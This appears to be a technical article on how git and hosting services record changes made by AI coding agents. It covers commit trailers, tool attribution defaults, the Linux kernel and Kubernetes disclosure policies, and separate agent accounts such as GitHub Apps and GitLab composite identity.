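# Attributing and reverting changes made by AI agents in version control

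## How git records a change and what it leaves out about agents

Attributing a change to an AI agent means establishing that the agent, and not a person, produced it, and reverting the change means removing it. Both rely on version control, software that stores successive states of a project's files and some information about where each state came from. The dominant version control system is git, which Linus Torvalds wrote in 2005 for the developers of the Linux kernel. Teams usually keep a shared copy of their git repository on a hosting service such as GitHub.

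A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which a language model receives a task, calls a tool such as a file editor or a command-line shell, gets the result back, and continues until its output signals that the task is finished. Agents that commit code mostly do so by running git in that shell. Git is about twenty years older than these agents, and its format has no field for recording them.

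### One change from edit to deployment

Suppose Ana, a developer at an online shop, finds that the site rounds discounts wrongly. She asks an agent in her terminal to fix it. The agent changes twelve lines in one file and runs the tests. Ana reads the result, rewrites two of the twelve lines in her own editor, and tells the agent to commit and push.

At this point the change is only an edited file on Ana's laptop. The agent runs `git add`, which copies the file's new contents into the staging area, a list of what will go into the next commit. Then it runs `git commit`, and git turns that list into a stored snapshot of the whole project. According to Git's description of its data model, every commit must contain that snapshot, the ID of any commit it follows, an author, a committer and a message. Ana's would look something like this in raw form (the names and IDs are invented):

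```
tree 9c1f0e7ab5d24c3f8e6071b2d4a95c3e7f1806bd
parent 52e8d0a6c4b7193fe2d85a06cb41f79e3d60a81c
author Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1793610120 +0000
committer Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1793610120 +0000

Round the discount after tax
```

The `tree` line points to the snapshot, and the `parent` line points to the previous commit. A project's first commit has no parent, and a commit that merges two branches has two. The author is whoever wrote the change and the committer is whoever created the commit, so the two differ when, for example, a maintainer applies someone else's patch. The long number is the time in seconds since the start of 1970. Some commits have additional fields, such as a cryptographic signature that shows which key signed the commit.

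Git computes each commit's ID by hashing its contents, so changing a name or date produces a different commit with a different ID. Even "amending" a commit creates a new one. This protects the text from later tampering but doesn't ensure that it was accurate when written.

Git also doesn't store a list of edits. To show what a commit changed, it compares the commit's snapshot with its parent's. The agent's ten surviving lines and Ana's two therefore appear in the history as a single twelve-line difference.

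The agent then runs `git push`, which sends the new commit to the shared repository and moves Ana's branch there to point at it. (A branch is a named pointer to the latest commit in a line of work.) Ana opens a pull request, which is GitHub's way of proposing that a branch be merged into the main one. Her colleague Ben reads it and merges it, creating a merge commit with two parents. A deployment script then builds the main branch and puts the result into service. Git doesn't record the deployment, so finding out later which commit was live at ten o'clock depends on the deployment system's own records.

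### Author, committer and pusher

The name in Ana's commit comes from her laptop. Git first checks certain environment variables, then the `user.name` and `user.email` settings, and if neither is set, it uses things like the computer's login name. According to git's manual, the name can take any form and "has no effect on authentication". Command options override the author and date for a single commit, so in practice anyone who can run git can write any name and any date.

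GitHub's web pages make these names look more reliable than they are by showing a profile picture and an account link beside each commit. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that GitHub links a commit to the account with the same email address. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a commit dated 9 January 2026 in which an attacker used the name and email of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel. GitHub linked the commit to Rauch's account. It was also visible under the address of `actions/checkout`, a widely used project that had never merged it.

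GitHub does check the account that pushes, requiring a credential such as a key or an access token before it accepts anything. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a history of pushes, merges and force-pushes, each tied to an authenticated user. On the self-hosted Enterprise product, administrators can also see details such as the IP address, the git client, and the branch's position before and after the push, according to *Viewing push logs*.

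The push record is much better evidence than the author line, but it is coarser. One push can contain dozens of commits by several people, and Ben can legitimately push commits that list Ana as the author. The push record also has a further weakness for agents.

### What the agent inherits

When Ana starts an agent in her terminal, the operating system runs it under her user account. The agent's `git commit` reads the same settings as hers and writes her name on both identity lines. Its `git push` uses the same saved key or token. Git fetches the credential itself, so Ana doesn't have to hand over a password and none has to reach the model. GitHub then correctly authenticates the push as coming from Ana's account. The raw commit above would be the same if Ana had typed all twelve lines and run every command herself.

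Coding agents are designed to act with the developer's access. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that the company's coding agent can run any command the developer could run in the terminal, including git. Permission settings can make the agent ask first, though Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can write anywhere the developer's account can. The default sandbox for local sessions of OpenAI's agent Codex blocks network access, so the agent cannot push until the developer allows it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy adds the GitHub credential to outgoing traffic, so the credential never enters the machine where the agent works. This makes the credential harder to steal, but the agent still acts on GitHub with whatever access the developer connected.

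*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) measures how far this inheritance distorted one project's history. The project produced a computer-checked proof of 126,367 lines, all written by language models. Git's author field nonetheless credits human accounts with 2,314 of the 2,778 commits, or 83%. Of those, 324 name an agent as co-author in the message, which leaves 1,990 commits, 72% of the total, with no sign of an agent. The team traces the gap to the early months, when agents in local terminals inherited the host machine's git credentials and committed without any marker; separate agent identities came later. The team could correct the count only because it knew from outside git that people had written none of the code. That correction isn't possible in an ordinary project, where people and agents both write code.

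### The questions inside "who made this change?"

For most of git's history, a single name was a reasonable answer to the question of who made a change, since the person who typed it had usually also decided to make it and would be contacted if it failed. An agent separates these roles. Someone who asks who made Ana's fix may want to know any of six things. Each has an answer, but git and GitHub record little of that information.

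| Question | Answer for Ana's fix | What git and GitHub hold |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool typed it? | The agent, except for two lines from Ana's editor | Nothing |
| Which person asked for it? | Ana | Her name, which would be there whoever had asked |
| Who reviewed it? | Ana before the commit, Ben before the merge | Ben's account, as the one that merged |
| Which session produced it? | The one Ana started that morning | Nothing |
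| Which lines came from the session? | Ten of the twelve | Twelve changed lines under Ana's name |
| Who answers for it? | Ana and Ben, if that is the team's rule | No field for it |

Even a public dispute can leave it unclear whether an AI agent wrote a change. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines in an open-source media player. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and the contributor replied that AI tools had only done autocompletion. The commits had no agent marker, and the available evidence doesn't show who was right. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that neither a human account nor a missing marker shows that somebody worked without AI.

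A marker would not fully settle attribution either, because a label on a pull request covers the whole request and doesn't show who wrote each commit. The code also keeps changing afterwards. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Claude Code's pull requests in which 45.1% of the merged ones went through further changes.

Robbes and colleagues note that a repository usually doesn't show how much a human supervised or edited the agent's work, or what the original instruction was, unless the agent was working from a public issue. Someone reading Ana's commit a year later can't tell whether she corrected the fix or never looked at it. The best evidence is probably on her laptop. Claude Code, for example, writes each message, command and result of a session to a text file in the developer's home directory, according to Anthropic's documentation. Such a file could identify the tool and the session,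 and most likely the ten lines too, if somebody keeps it and can match it to the commit.

Ben's merge shows only that his account accepted the change. He may have read every line or none, and an agent with his credentials could have done the merge for him. The discussion around a change has the same problem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* reports that agents in the proof project used developers' GitHub credentials to post 782 replies to review comments, and that GitHub lists every one under a user account.

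Responsibility for a change depends on what the team or the employer has decided, so no log could establish it. The nearest thing in git is a `Signed-off-by` line at the end of the commit message. Git's manual leaves the line's meaning to each project; in some, it certifies that the committer has the right to submit the work. But git adds the line whenever someone runs `git commit` with the `-s` option, and it uses the committer's configured name, so an agent in Ana's terminal can sign off as Ana.

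### Operations that undo or rewrite a change

Suppose the fix breaks the shop's checkout page. The team can revert it by adding a new commit that applies the opposite of the earlier commit's change. The faulty commit stays in the history, and colleagues who already have it just receive one more commit. A revert only restores files under version control. *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* (jpaul.me) points out that it doesn't repair database rows the bad code has damaged, and that anyone who opens the old commit can still see a password leaked in it.

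A reset moves a branch to another commit, usually an older one, so that the commits after it drop off the branch. With the `--hard` option, it also discards uncommitted edits. Git's reflog records where each branch used to point, and for some weeks a developer can usually recover dropped commits from it. The reflog exists only on the machine where the reset happened.

Applying a reset to the shared copy requires a force-push. Git normally rejects a push that would drop commits from the remote branch. The force option disables that check, and Git's manual warns that the remote repository can lose commits as a result. If Ben had pushed his own work in the meantime, the force-push would remove it from the shared branch along with Ana's fix.

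A squash merge combines all the commits of a branch into one new commit when the branch is merged. This keeps the changes but affects what a team can trace later. If the agent had committed its twelve lines first and Ana had committed her two corrections separately, the branch history would have kept the two contributions apart, but a squash merge would have combined them on the main branch.

A deployment rollback restores an earlier release without changing the repository. It is often the quickest way to get a broken checkout page working again. The faulty commit stays on the main branch, so the next routine deployment will ship it again unless someone reverts it first.

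## Commit trailers that name an AI tool

Before a team can revert an agent's commit, it has to find it. The simplest aid is a line in the commit message that names the tool. Git has no field for agents, so tool makers and projects have turned to trailers, the structured lines at the end of a message that developers already used for sign-offs. If Ana's agent were Claude Code, her message might look like this:

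```
Round the discount after tax

The old code rounded first, so some orders came out a cent too high.

Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The trailer is part of the commit, so everyone who clones the repository gets it. But it is only text, and git doesn't check whether Claude contributed to the change.

### Trailer syntax and search

A trailer has a key, a colon and a value. The key can contain letters, digits and hyphens but no spaces, and git ignores capitalisation when looking up a key. The value can be anything. For example, GitHub's Copilot agent uses an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer to link to a session log.

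Git looks for trailers only in the last paragraph of the message, which must follow a blank line. If every line in that paragraph has the right form, git accepts them all. If the paragraph also contains ordinary text, at least a quarter of its lines must be trailers, and at least one must be a kind that git generates itself, such as `Signed-off-by`, or that the user has configured. If Ana adds a closing paragraph such as "Ben has seen this" below the co-author line, git no longer treats the co-author line as a trailer, although readers can still see it.

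For this reason it is safer to search the whole message than to rely on git's parser. This command lists commits that carry the common markers:

```
git log --all -i -E --date=short --format='%h %ad %an: %s' \
  --grep='^co-authored-by:.*(noreply@(anthropic|openai)\.com|copilot|cursor)' \
  --grep='^(ai-)?assisted-by:' \
  --grep='generated with .*(claude|crush)'
```

The `--all` option covers every branch and tag in the local copy, `-i` ignores capitalisation, and `-E` turns on the pattern syntax used here. A commit needs to match only one of the three patterns. The first pattern matches Anthropic's and OpenAI's no-reply addresses because a search for "Claude" would also return commits that name people called Claude. Each result shows a short commit ID, the date, the recorded author and the subject line.

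To see only what git itself recognises as trailers, a team can have git print them:

```
git log --format='%h %(trailers:key=Co-authored-by,key=Assisted-by,separator=%x2C )'
```

The second command prints a line for every commit, with nothing after the ID if git found no matching trailer. Comparing the two outputs shows which markers are no longer in the last paragraph of the commit message. Neither command can identify an agent's commit that has no marker.

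### Who writes the line

The model often writes the trailer itself. According to its documentation, the coding tool Seal puts an instruction in its system prompt, the text a model receives before any task. The instruction tells the model to append a co-author line to every commit message, and switching off the co-author option deletes it. A trailer produced this way depends on the model following the instruction each time.

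An editor can also add the line with ordinary code, as Microsoft's VS Code does. Hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically at fixed points such as just before it stores a commit, can add or delete trailers. Git doesn't copy hooks when somebody clones a repository, so a team that depends on one has to install it on every machine. Developers can also add the line themselves by typing it or running `git commit --trailer "Assisted-by: LLM"`.

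The finished commit doesn't show which of these happened. Developers can also choose the name in the trailer. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for its agent Codex gives `Jane Doe <jane@example.com>` as an example value for the attribution setting, so a developer could make the agent's trailer name a person.

### What the different wordings claim

`Co-authored-by` is the strongest of these trailers because it credits the tool as an author. GitHub popularised it for crediting a second person, whose name appears beside the author's. The Apache Software Foundation's unofficial draft *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* points out that only a natural person can be an author under US law, but it accepts `co-authored-by: Claude` from projects that want it as a record of where the code came from, with no legal meaning.

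`Assisted-by` means that a tool helped but the human is still the author. The Budgie desktop's developers reserve `Co-authored-by` for people and use `Assisted-by` when a tool did a substantial part of the work, according to a participant in an online discussion started by the developer hughsie. Another participant objected to using `Co-authored-by` for tools because it fills the history with bogus email addresses.

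"Generated with" suggests that the tool produced the change but doesn't indicate how much of it. Git treats the phrase as ordinary text because it contains a space. In brewpirate's copy of Claude Code's settings, from the time of the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the default commit message has a "Generated with" line, then a blank line and the co-author trailer. Without the blank line, the two would share a paragraph, and git would recognise neither as a trailer unless that paragraph also contained a sign-off or a configured key.

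| Line | What it asserts | How software treats it |
|---|---|---|
| `Co-authored-by: Claude <…>` | The tool shares authorship | Git parses it; GitHub displays a co-author |
| `Assisted-by: LLM` | A tool helped a human author | Git parses it; the Linux kernel's patch checker tests its format |
| "Generated with Claude Code" | The tool produced the change, or some of it | Git treats it as ordinary text |

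The coding agent Crush lets users choose between a co-author trailer, an assisted-by trailer and no trailer, as shown in its configuration code in the change *feat(config): migrate deprecated co_authored_by*. A separate setting controls a "Generated with Crush" line. Identical pieces of work can therefore carry different attributions if developers choose different settings.

### Defaults and off switches

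Most developers probably never touch these settings, so the maker's default largely decides which agents leave a mark.

| Tool | Default | How to switch the trailer off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Adds a co-author trailer naming the model | `"attribution": false` |
| Codex | Adds `Codex <noreply@openai.com>` if the `codex_git_commit` feature is on | `commit_attribution = ""` |
| VS Code | Adds nothing | `"git.addAICoAuthor": "off"` |
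| Crush | Adds a co-author trailer and a "Generated with" line | Trailer style `none`; the other line has its own switch |

Claude Code's attribution setting has changed form twice. In October 2025, Anthropic's settings page listed an option called `includeCoAuthoredBy`, which defaulted to true. *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits* (Velazquez, 2026) explains that by February 2026 developers set separate texts for commits and pull requests, and left either one empty to remove it. VelvetShark's guide, updated on 8 November 2026, and DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* both give the single `false` value in the table. DeployHQ's guide also calls `includeCoAuthoredBy` deprecated.

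A team that wants the trailer on every commit can't rely on the Claude Code settings file it shares through the repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer's private settings file for a project overrides the shared one, and settings that an organisation manages centrally override both. Claude Code normally keeps the private file out of git, so a developer can turn attribution off without colleagues seeing the setting. Managing the setting centrally prevents this, but the developer could still edit the commit message by hand.

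Codex marks its commits less often. It adds a trailer only when a certain feature is on, and an empty string in the setting disables the trailer even then. In March 2026, a researcher studying AI-assisted contributions asked on OpenAI's forum why the Codex commits in a dataset had no marker when Claude's often did (*Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*). In *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, Vaughan (2026) recommends that teams keep the setting in a file in the repository, and shows how to tie it to profiles so that an automated pipeline marks its commits while a profile for exploratory work leaves them unmarked. The developer picks the profile when starting the agent.

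Cursor, a code editor built around AI, has commonly marked its agent's commits with `Co-authored-by: Cursor <cursoragent@cursor.com>`, and it has its own attribution setting.

These differences distort any comparison between tools. A repository may appear to contain much more work by Claude Code than by Codex simply because one of them marks its commits by default.

### Copilot's false credits in VS Code

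A default can also go wrong in the other direction, as one in Microsoft's VS Code did in spring 2026. Version 1.110, released in March, introduced a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor` that could credit Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, when it had helped with a commit. The setting was off by default. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, the product manager Courtney Webster then submitted a one-word change to the default, from `off` to `all`. Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team reviewed and merged it on 16 April, and Microsoft published no release note about it.

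The new default reached users in version 1.117. Under `all`, any AI involvement added the trailer, including inline suggestions made as someone types. In the discussion *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, one developer reported getting a Copilot trailer after autocomplete changed a single variable name, and another reported getting one after accepting a suggested typo fix in a changelog.

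Copilot had done something in those cases, but a separate fault in the detection code credited it with work it had no part in. Developers found the trailer on commits even after they had turned off all of VS Code's AI features. One developer discarded a commit message that Copilot suggested and wrote a new one, but the commit still got the trailer. VS Code added the trailer after developers had finished their messages, so it never appeared in the message editor, and they discovered it only when they looked at the history.

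Some of them worried about their jobs. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* takes its title from a user who feared appearing to have used an AI tool their employer hadn't approved. Vasyura apologised on the forum Hacker News, saying the team had wanted to support something some customers expected and that other tools did the same. He also said Microsoft was reversing the change because of the bug, not the backlash, and confirmed that testing had caught the bug before release. The explanation didn't convince commenters.

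Microsoft narrowed the behaviour in version 1.118. A further fix, planned for 1.119, restored `off` as the default and corrected the detection.

The false trailers remain in the repositories where people pushed them, because removing one means rewriting that commit and every commit after it. A search for Copilot's work will therefore return commits that a person wrote unaided, and commits don't record which version of VS Code made them. A Copilot trailer from the weeks after 16 April 2026 is weak evidence that Copilot contributed, and later trailers may also be false because some developers will have kept the faulty version for longer. Reverting every commit with such a trailer would remove human work along with the agent's.

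### The Linux kernel's argument over naming models

VS Code's users objected to trailers they hadn't asked for. Open-source projects have argued about whether the commit history should name AI tools at all, and the Linux kernel project has had the most thorough debate.

When developers first proposed a disclosure tag for the Linux kernel in July 2025, Kees Cook (2025) asked what automation would use it. He argued that how someone made a patch belongs in the prose of the commit message, where kernel developers already mention other tools. The kernel's maintainers discussed AI again at their summit late that year. Sasha Levin promised to write down what they had agreed, and the document shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

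That version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* asked for the agent, the model and any specialised analysis tools:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The Linux kernel project also banned agents from adding `Signed-off-by`. In the kernel, that line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which only a human can legally do. The human who signs off must review the AI's code and takes full responsibility for it. Git doesn't enforce the ban, so an agent can still add the line with `git commit -s`.

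The kernel's patch checker expected an email address after the new tag, and in one mailing-list message it rejected `Gemini:gemini-3.1-pro` as an unrecognised address. Harry Wentland wrote a patch to make the checker accept the format. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied to the patch in March and proposed a paragraph for the main guide to submitting patches, which didn't mention the requirement.

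On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner (2026) posted a patch called *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, which reduced the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Brauner complained that the kernel's history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies and asked what anyone gained from knowing the model. He wrote that most people outside the core group didn't disclose their AI use anyway, and that he would have preferred to drop the requirement.

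In a reply that day, Corbet recalled two reasons for recording the model. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, developers could find the commits it might have tainted. They could do the same if a model turned out to tend to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet wouldn't guess whether either use would ever matter. Mark Brown (2026) remembered a more immediate purpose, helping reviewers judge patches, but wasn't sure that the differences they saw came from the tools rather than the people using them.

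In hughsie's earlier exchange, a developer called ebassi argued that disclosing AI use helps a reviewer before the merge but does little in the log afterwards, unless someone goes through the log in five years and has to revert a commit because it was AI-assisted. He clearly thought this far-fetched. Corbet's two cases make it less far-fetched, because a court ruling or a newly discovered weakness could come years after the merge.

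A better objection is that the people whose patches most need the tag tend to leave it out. Jakub Kicinski (2026), who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, argued that these are inexperienced developers who trust a model's output, and that they omit the tag from shame or because they want full credit. If he is right, searching for the tag finds careful contributors' commits but misses many of the risky ones. Kicinski had already set his git hooks to strip the tags, to keep the networking history free of advertising. He wanted contributors to spend their effort explaining in plain English how they found a bug and whether they could trigger it.

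Corbet agreed that widespread neglect of the rule was a problem, and said the project should either enforce it or drop it. Some people did comply, and 706 commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2 had the tag. Corbet later explained the neglect more charitably than Kicinski had, saying that in his experience with documentation patches, many contributors didn't know the rule. When he asked, they tended to apologise and add the tag from then on. Both men were generalising from the patches they handle, and nobody in the discussion had a count of undisclosed AI use.

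On 2 July Jeff Layton posted a rival patch that deleted the requirement. He argued that it made little sense to collect unreliable data for a purpose nobody could state. Greg Kroah-Hartman, whose answer Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) quoted in full, asked Layton to keep it. Kroah-Hartman wanted to know that a language model was involved so that he could review the patch accordingly, and he didn't care what name people put in the tag. He said the tag was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel, and that he could ask if he suspected someone of leaving it out.

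Laurent Pinchart (2026) wanted contributors to disclose AI use outside the permanent history, either in the cover letter or in the part of an emailed patch that git discards when a maintainer applies it. Reviewers would still see the disclosure. Brauner, in a message that Carlos Maiolino (2026) quoted with approval, suggested letting each part of the kernel set its own rule. As an example, Brauner pointed to the policy he had brought to systemd, the software that starts and manages services on many Linux systems. That policy treats AI like any traditional tool and forbids crediting it as an author or co-author.

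Developers also disagreed about what was worth recording. In a message on Layton's patch, one argued that the coding tool now matters as well as the model, since the same model can run in different tools. Another saw no more point in naming a language model than in naming a compiler. Konstantin Ryabitsev described a more useful format when Corbet circulated a final version of Brauner's patch on 22 July. He had taught an agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which shows roughly what the model did without advertising anyone. He didn't ask for this to be included in the rule.

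Corbet was nervous about deciding policy himself and asked the kernel's technical advisory board whether it agreed. He also asked whether the maintainer who stripped the tag would stop if it were shorter. Several developers approved the patch, and Linus Torvalds merged it on 20 August 2026 for Linux 7.3. Corbet called it a "(hopefully) consensus change" in the kernel's change log. The same set of updates also adapted the patch checker.

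Under the Linux kernel's current rule, AI-assisted commits should therefore carry `Assisted-by: LLM`, plus the names of any specialised analysis tools, and agents still may not add sign-offs. An AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug must add the tag to its own commit and leave a human to send the patch. The rule doesn't mention maintainers who strip tags.

The compromise gives Kroah-Hartman the signal he wanted and removes the advertising, but it rules out both uses Corbet had recalled. If a court ruled against one company's model, developers could list every commit tagged under the new rule but couldn't tell which ones involved that model. Older commits keep their model names, so anyone searching kernel history has to handle two formats.

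### Kubernetes keeps disclosure out of the commit

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, also requires contributors to disclose AI use, but in the pull request description. They may not list an AI as co-author or use `assisted-by`, `co-developed` or similar trailers. The project's steering committee published the rule on 10 April 2026 in Kat Cosgrove's *Updates to the AI usage policy* (2026).

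Kubernetes bans AI co-authors for a legal reason. Every contributor has to sign a contributor licence agreement, which sets the terms on which the project may use the code, and an AI can't sign one. The project's automated check used to ignore co-authors but now includes them, so a pull request fails if a co-author trailer names an agent.

`Assisted-by` doesn't claim authorship, so the legal argument doesn't apply to it. The committee banned it because a company whose tool appeared in a merged commit could advertise that Kubernetes uses and endorses its product. The committee said it had already seen this trend in the project. The Linux kernel responded to the same complaint by removing the product name. Kubernetes could presumably have done the same, but its rule bans every such trailer, even a generic one.

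In June, Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) put more weight on accountability. If something breaks, a person has to understand why and be able to fix it. Contributors must answer review comments themselves, and those who can't explain a change that AI helped write will have their pull requests closed.

Brendan Burns of Microsoft objected to the April announcement. He asked why Kubernetes accepts pull requests from Dependabot, a bot that updates software dependencies, but not from Copilot. He called it "busy work" to have to recreate Copilot's pull request just so that the commits came from his own account. Benjamin Elder, a committee member speaking for himself, replied that the foundation behind Kubernetes needs a human to refer back to for legal purposes. He presumed that Dependabot was acceptable because its updates are mechanical and involve no creative choices.

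Burns's complaint also matters for tracing code, because recreating the pull request replaces the agent's name in the commits with a human one. The disclosure then remains only in the pull request's description, which is stored on GitHub, not in the git repository. A developer with a clone of Kubernetes can't find these changes with `git log`. She would have to match each commit to its pull request and read the description. That is manageable for one suspicious commit, but checking thousands takes a script with access to GitHub, and the script may miss some disclosures because contributors can word them however they like.

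### Apache and the projects in between

The Apache Software Foundation leaves the choice to its projects. Its draft accepts a co-author trailer for an AI tool and also presents a proposed `ai-assisted-by` trailer, which would avoid suggesting that the tool was an author, but it mandates neither. For Apache's database Cloudberry, *Guidelines for AI-assisted Contributions* asks contributors to tick a box on the pull request when it includes significant AI-generated code. They can also add an `Assisted-by` trailer in the kernel's style. Minor help such as autocomplete needs no disclosure. Under that rule, most of the trivial credits in VS Code users' commits would not have appeared.

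Kubernetes forbids commit trailers that name an AI tool, but some projects built around it have different rules. KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes, says contributors should disclose AI use in a searchable trailer and accepts `Assisted-by`, `Co-authored-by` or `Generated-by`. Rook, which manages storage on Kubernetes, wants disclosure in the pull request and considers trailers unnecessary but allows them.

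## Separate accounts for agents

A commit trailer doesn't help if someone omits or removes it. Giving the agent its own account on the hosting service adds a second source of evidence, because the service then records the agent's pushes under that account. But an agent's name in the commit history doesn't prove that it has its own account, since it may still be pushing with a developer's key.

There are three common arrangements. If Ana's agent pushes its fix to a branch that deploys automatically, the records will typically look like this:

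| How the agent works | Name in the commit | Account in the hosting service's log | Account in the deployment log |
|---|---|---|---|
| It commits and pushes as Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| It commits under its own name but pushes with Ana's credentials | The agent | Ana | Ana |
| It has its own account and credentials | Usually the agent | The agent | The agent |

The deployment log is less helpful than the table suggests, because Ben's merge starts the deployment at Ana's shop and the log will probably list Ben in every case. To find the agent, the team has to trace the commits behind the release from its commit ID. An agent appears in these records mainly when its own push starts a pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and sometimes deploy code. For example, Cursor's hosted agents on GitLab.com push as a bot user belonging to the project, and their pipelines run as that user, according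 to a reply in *Gitlab with repositoryDependencies*.

### Changing only the name in the commit

The cheapest way to separate Ana's commits from her agent's is to set four environment variables for the agent:

```
GIT_AUTHOR_NAME="Ana's agent"
GIT_AUTHOR_EMAIL="ana-agent@example.com"
GIT_COMMITTER_NAME="Ana's agent"
GIT_COMMITTER_EMAIL="ana-agent@example.com"
```

Christian Tietze, in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, recommends putting such values in Claude Code's settings file, where they apply when Claude Code commits but not when the developer commits from another program. `git log --author="Ana's agent"` then lists the agent's commits. Tietze argues that if Claude wrote both the change and its summary, an honest history should name Claude as the author.

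Few developers seem to do this. When Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025, they found about 38,200 matches for Claude as a commit's author, compared with 2.7 million for Anthropic's no-reply address as author or co-author.

GitHub still attributes the push to Ana's account, because these variables don't change the credential. Ana could give the agent its own access token. GitHub's organisation audit log has fields for a token's ID and hash, so a team could separate logged actions that used the agent's token from those that used hers, although both would still appear under Ana's account name. The team could also revoke the agent's token without affecting Ana's access.

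### Machine users, app installations and service accounts

One way to give an agent its own account is to set up a machine user, which is an ordinary GitHub user account created for automation. The account has its own login and keys, and GitHub attributes whatever the agent does through it to that account.

Most hosted agents use a GitHub App instead. An administrator installs the app in an organisation and chooses which repositories it can access. GitHub notes that the app keeps working after the person who installed it leaves the organisation. GitHub recommends using an installation token when activity should appear under the app's name. The app can also act for a particular user, with a token that the user has authorised.

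The hosting service GitLab has service accounts, which are bot users that can't sign in through a browser. Each account can belong to one group of projects or to a whole GitLab installation.

### GitHub's Copilot cloud agent

Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers. A developer gives it a task, and it commits to a branch and opens a pull request. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains that Copilot is the author of every commit and the person who set the task is the co-author. By default, Claude Code lists the human as author and Claude as co-author.

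This makes searches for Copilot's work more reliable. The faulty version of VS Code added Copilot as a co-author, so searching the author field for Copilot avoids those false credits. The agent's commits are also signed, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*.

Copilot's account has limits that Ana's may not have. It can't merge pull requests or push to the default branch, and GitHub applies a repository's other branch rules to it as it would to a person. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* adds that if a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count. By default, someone with write access must also approve automated workflows on the pull request before they run.

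The audit log has more detail than the commit. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a filter, `actor:Copilot`, which lets enterprise owners list the agent's activity over the last 180 days. Each event has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `action` | What the agent did, such as `pull_request.create` |
| `actor_is_agent` | Always true for these events |
| `agent_session_id` | The session behind the event, if there was one |
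| `user` | The person who initiated it |

These fields let a team identify the agent, the person and the session without trusting the commit message. The security company Cantina points out that the log doesn't include prompts that someone sends to Copilot on their own machine. A team that wants a longer history also has to export the events.

### Devin, Jules and Cursor

Other hosted agents also have accounts, but their makers let users hide the agent's name to different degrees.

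| Agent | Author of its commits | Can the user be sole author? | Who opens the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | No | Copilot |
| Devin | Depends on a setting | Yes | Devin or the user |
| Jules | Jules by default | Yes | Jules by default |
| Cursor's hosted agent | Cursor Agent | No | `cursor[bot]` or the user |

Cognition's agent, Devin, connects to GitHub through an app that serves the whole organisation. *Devin GitHub integration* explains that users can also link their own GitHub accounts, and an administrator can then have Devin open pull requests as those users. The options for commit authorship include "Devin only", "You only" and several combinations. Each user picks their own unless an enterprise administrator sets one for everyone, so two Devin commits in the same repository can name different authors.

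Google's agent Jules used to author every commit itself. Google's *Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you* (2026) introduced co-authored and user-only modes, partly because developers' GitHub contribution graphs didn't reflect the work they had initiated. The setting applies to every repository and to scheduled tasks. In user-only mode, Jules can therefore run a scheduled task while the developer is away and record them as the sole author of the resulting commits.

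Cursor's hosted agents always commit as Cursor Agent and add the person who started the run as co-author, according to a staff reply in the forum thread *Cloud Agent*. The setting that turns off Cursor's attribution affects only agents on the developer's machine, according to another reply, in *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*. The pull request can still appear under a person's name. Cursor's staff say in *Cursor automation create pr as "cursor" instead of as user* that the service opens it as the user if that user has connected a personal GitHub account, and as `cursor[bot]` otherwise.

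Companies can also run Cursor's cloud agents on their own machines. Staff explain in *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted* that the agent then pushes with whatever credentials the machine holds, which may belong to a developer, and that the company can set any author name. But a staff reply in *Cloud Agent* says the software sets the author name to Cursor's and doesn't let users change it. A team should check its first few commits before relying on either answer.

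### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab connects an agent to a person through the access token, an arrangement called composite identity that it introduced in January 2025 (GitLab, 2025). When Ana starts an agent, GitLab issues a token that belongs to a service account but also contains Ana's user ID. GitLab allows a request made with the token only if both Ana and the service account have access.

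The agent also gets the lower of two roles, the user's or its service account's. In an example from GitLab's user guide, *Composite identity*, a person with the Maintainer role runs an agent whose service account has the lower Developer role, so the agent works as a Developer.

GitLab then divides the credit. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a separate guide for its own programmers, sets out the rules for a change that a person requested and the agent pushed with git:

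- The commit's author is the service account.
- The commit's committer is Ana.
- The merge request, GitLab's equivalent of a pull request, has Ana as its author.
- The audit event belongs to the service account, with "on behalf of" and Ana's username after its name. Separate fields such as `human_author_id` identify her. This applies from GitLab 19.3.

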